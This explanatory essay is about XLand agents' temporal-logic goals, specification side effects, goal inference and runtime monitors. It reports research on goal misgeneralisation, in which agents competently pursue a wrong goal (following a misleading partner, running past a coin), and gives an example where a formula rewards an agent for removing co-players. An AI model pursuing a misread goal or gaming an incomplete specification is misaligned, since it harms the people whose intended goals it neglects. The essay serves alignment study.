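Even when every atom is clear, people may not foresee what a formula allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 adults and a grid version of capture the flag. The blue team had to avoid the red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. Each participant saw 30 specifications in signal temporal logic, which adds time intervals and numerical limits to temporal logic. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

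Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored 50 per cent. When a specification allowed blue to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. This is the more dangerous mistake, since it means approving a faulty goal.

Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such formulas were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except the authors.

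XLand's goals are shorter and have no time intervals, so people might check them more accurately. But it is easier to understand each condition in a formula than to foresee every way of meeting them all. Stop Rolling, for example, has only two negated atoms, yet it rewarded an agent for repeatedly dropping the sphere.

Alternatively, people could judge examples. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user who cannot write temporal logic labels sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable, and answers questions in plain language when able to. Each label rules out every candidate formula that disagrees with it. If each label ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels would narrow a million formulas to one.

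In the researchers' example, a service robot has to pick something up and deliver it. The simulated user accepts a sequence in which the delivery follows the pickup and rejects one in which both happen in the same step. This lets the user show that the order matters without writing a formula. But the sequences contain only events someone chose to record. If they include pickups and deliveries but not broken vases, the user cannot reject a delivery for breaking a vase.

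### What a formula leaves out

A formula places no condition on anything it does not mention. Suppose an XLand agent has the goal hold(me, purple sphere) and earns one point for each timestep it holds the sphere. A black pyramid stands in the way, at the edge of a platform. The direct route takes 40 timesteps and knocks the pyramid off, while a detour takes 60 timesteps and leaves it in place. Over a 900-step episode, the direct route earns 860 points and the detour 840, so the best policy is to knock the pyramid off.

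The designer could add an atom to protect it:

- hold(me, purple sphere) and on(black pyramid, white floor)

The agent now loses reward if it knocks the pyramid off, but also if a co-player takes the pyramid away. If the agent has the tagging gadget, it can prevent this by removing the co-player from the world for three seconds at a time. The designer wanted the agent to leave the pyramid alone, but the new formula rewards it for guarding the pyramid against everyone else.

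The yellow cube next to the pyramid needs protection too, as do the other objects. Apart from the purple sphere, XLand's atoms cover eight objects:

| Relation among the other eight objects | Atoms |
|---|---|
| near | 28 |
| see | 28 |
| on | 48 |
| Total | 104 |

An option can hold at most three atoms. Suppose the designer removed this limit and required all 104 atoms to keep their starting values. If a player's body counts as an obstacle, walking between two cubes would make a "see" atom false and stop the reward, even though it does no damage. The agent could still throw the slabs around, because no atom includes them. It could also tip the pyramid onto its side, as long as the pyramid stayed on the white floor.

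A longer list of atoms would fix these faults, but designers can only list the side effects they have thought of. Rules against side effects also need exceptions. A household robot should not normally break a window, but it should if someone is trapped in a fire.

One reply is that the agent should treat the formula as evidence of what a person wants, not as a complete statement. In the example, the detour loses 20 points. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that the person cares whether the pyramid falls, and that if they do, its fall would be as bad for them as losing 500 points. The direct route then has an expected loss of 500p points, so the detour is better whenever p is above 4 per cent. An agent that treats the formula as complete sets p to 0 and always takes the direct route. An uncertain agent also has a reason to ask the person, if asking takes little time or effort.

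For this to work, the agent needs reasonable estimates of what people mind, and XLand offers little to learn them from. A pyramid carefully balanced on a shelf in someone's home would be a clue to somebody's wishes. In most XLand worlds, a program places the objects, so their positions give no such clue.

Language models can draw on a vast amount of human writing for such estimates. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes giving GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the hypothetical goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to pursue the goal regardless of the consequences, and raised competing aims that the prompt had not mentioned, such as saving lives and preventing suffering. This is an advantage over a system that has only a formula. But a single conversation is weak evidence of how a model would act during a long task in which ignoring a side effect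 saved time.

### Agents that infer another player's goal

In 2021 a reader proposed a way to train this kind of inference in XLand. The proposal was a comment on Daniel Kokotajlo's LessWrong post sharing DeepMind's announcement, *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*. The reader worried that the agents used their goals only as information about how to earn reward, so the training would not make them corrigible (open to correction by people).

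The proposal would give each ordinary agent one or more assistants. An assistant would receive the agent's stated goal and its own view of the world, but would have to work out the agent's true reward by watching the agent act. This applies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a helper tries to maximise another player's reward without knowing exactly what it is.

In XLand, the stated goal completely determines the reward, so the designers would need to hide part of the formula to give the assistant something to infer. For example, they could tell the assistant that the agent wants to hold the purple sphere, but not that the agent also wants the yellow cube to stay off the red floor. If the agent kept moving the cube away from that floor, the assistant could learn to do the same. However, these preferences would all be built from XLand's fixed list of object relations, and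 human preferences have no such list.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) introduced GoalCycle3D, where DeepMind trained agents on a related problem. Like XLand, GoalCycle3D divides a task into a world, a game and co-players. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order that it does not know in advance. It gains 1 point for each correct visit and loses 1 for each incorrect one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve, so it helps to watch a co-player who knows the order. The trained agents learned the order by following expert co-players, including humans they had never met, and could continue after the expert left.

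In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the expert with a co-player that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, even though its inputs included its past reward. Ideally, it would have started looking for the right order itself after the first penalty. It had learned to follow its partner, which had always been a good way to earn reward during training. An assistant trained to infer goals could fail in the same way, by learning to copy another player's actions instead of working out what that player wants.

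### When the agent learns a different goal

Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with the correct reward remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from losing the ability to act, which happened when the researchers turned the GoalCycle3D agent's view upside down and it got stuck, doing nothing coherent. An agent stuck like this would usually earn a total of 0 or 1, whereas competently following the wrong partner led to large losses.

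*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, an agent was trained on a platform game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Moving right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so training had not favoured either goal. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

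The formula determines which behaviour training rewards, but the agent can learn anything that earned the same reward in the training worlds. This is a serious objection to the hopeful argument because it applies even if the vocabulary is perfect and the formula is complete.

XLand has some protection against this, because its goals and maps keep changing and a fixed habit such as moving right would fail most tasks. The agent could still connect part of the formula with the wrong feature of the world. If the yellow cube stood on the highest platform in every training world, for example, the agent could learn to treat near(me, yellow cube) as "go to the highest platform", and it would earn full reward until somebody moved the cube.

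Stooke and colleagues did not run such a test. Their held-out worlds came from much the same range as the training worlds, so most features that occurred together in training also occurred together in the tests. Their experiment with a goal that changed mid-episode would not reveal whether an agent misread the old and new goals in the same way.

The agents' failures on the hand-written tasks don't settle the question either. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents fell into the chasm in the gap tasks because they assumed they could not get trapped. But under Shah and colleagues' definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task and its behaviour fits some other goal. An agent trapped in the chasm does not clearly meet either condition. A better example is AdA, the 2023 agent, which tended to go to the black cube although its goal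 named the yellow one.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents learn when several would fit their training. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

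The agents' choices were mostly consistent. A model with one score per object predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the pairings that were not used to fit it. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If both training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the others, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences.

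In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, colour had mattered more than shape. After training to reach a yellow line, their agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Designers therefore can't assume that agents will favour the same kind of feature. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training tasks, and it might eventually help designers foresee problems. Their agents did not receive a goal as an input, so the results may not carry over directly to agents like XLand's.

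Researchers disagree about how much this matters for more capable systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts that some goal misgeneralisation will occur and go undetected, but argues that the known examples are mild and that many depend on very simple systems. It adds that any current language model could explain the mistakes these agents make.

Some of the known examples involve language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each one, the model had to ask for two unknown values. When they asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher often asked "What's 6?" before answering. The mistake is harmless and does not support a prediction of catastrophe, but it shows that a large model can also draw the wrong goal from correct examples. Their argument about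 severe harm rests on hypothetical cases in which much more powerful systems competently pursue a wrong goal and so do more damage than incompetent ones would.

### What alignment researchers made of XLand in 2021

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagreed about XLand from the start. One, who worked at DeepMind, thought the project impressive but warned against reading too much into it. This researcher thought an agent can cope with changes in a feature of its tasks only if that feature varied a lot in training, and so predicted that the agents would fail in environments that looked very different from XLand and on objectives its goal language couldn't express, such as "move all the pyramids near each other".

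That example does fit XLand's language if there is one pyramid of each colour, because a designer can list the three pairs. The broader view about variety has held up well, and it explains why moving a few coins helped so much in the platform game. Brown and Young's results suggest that it is incomplete, since how prominent a feature is and the order of training also matter.

Kokotajlo was more impressed and compared the agents to GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model. He expected that two more papers and far more computing power would produce an equivalent of GPT-3 for agents. A critic replied that the physics never changed and that the goal language lacked "some" and "every". Kokotajlo offered to bet that agents with networks ten times larger, trained for ten times as long, would do decently on goals that used those words.

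DeepMind's next XLand agent had a larger network but simpler goals, so it did not test whether the goal language could be scaled up. Much more capable agents did arrive, but DeepMind built SIMA 2 on a large language model instead of extending XLand's logic. The expectation of rapid progress has therefore held up better than the expectation of how it would happen. The LessWrong essay on how the agents were trained also predicted that future versions would have a richer grammar. XLand 2.0 did not, though later work on temporal logic did.

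Another researcher, who had built reinforcement learning environments, doubted that anyone could express human values in such a limited syntax. The researcher wrote that a pretrained language model with goals in plain language would be a less worrying design. Developers have since moved in that direction. This approach helps with vocabulary and unstated preferences, but developers still need a way to check whether the agent has understood the goal and met it.

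### Narrow tasks that a program can check

These objections are much weaker for a task with a small vocabulary and a clear test of success. A delivery robot may need only a few conditions, such as whether it has picked up a parcel, is at the right door or is in a forbidden area. Sensors can detect all of these fairly reliably. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* notes that engineers already use temporal logic to verify systems against their requirements, to plan, and to monitor systems while they run.

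Monitoring avoids two of the problems above. Suppose a program stops the robot whenever the formula "never enter the loading bay while a person is there" is about to become false. The formula does not have to include everything people want, because it only limits the robot's behaviour. The monitor also works if the robot has learned the wrong goal, because it responds only to where the robot is going.

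The monitor still depends on its atoms being evaluated correctly. If its sensor misses one person in a hundred, the robot will enter an occupied bay about once for every hundred times it should have stopped. Engineers can measure that error rate and improve the sensor, because people agree on what it means for someone to be in a loading bay.
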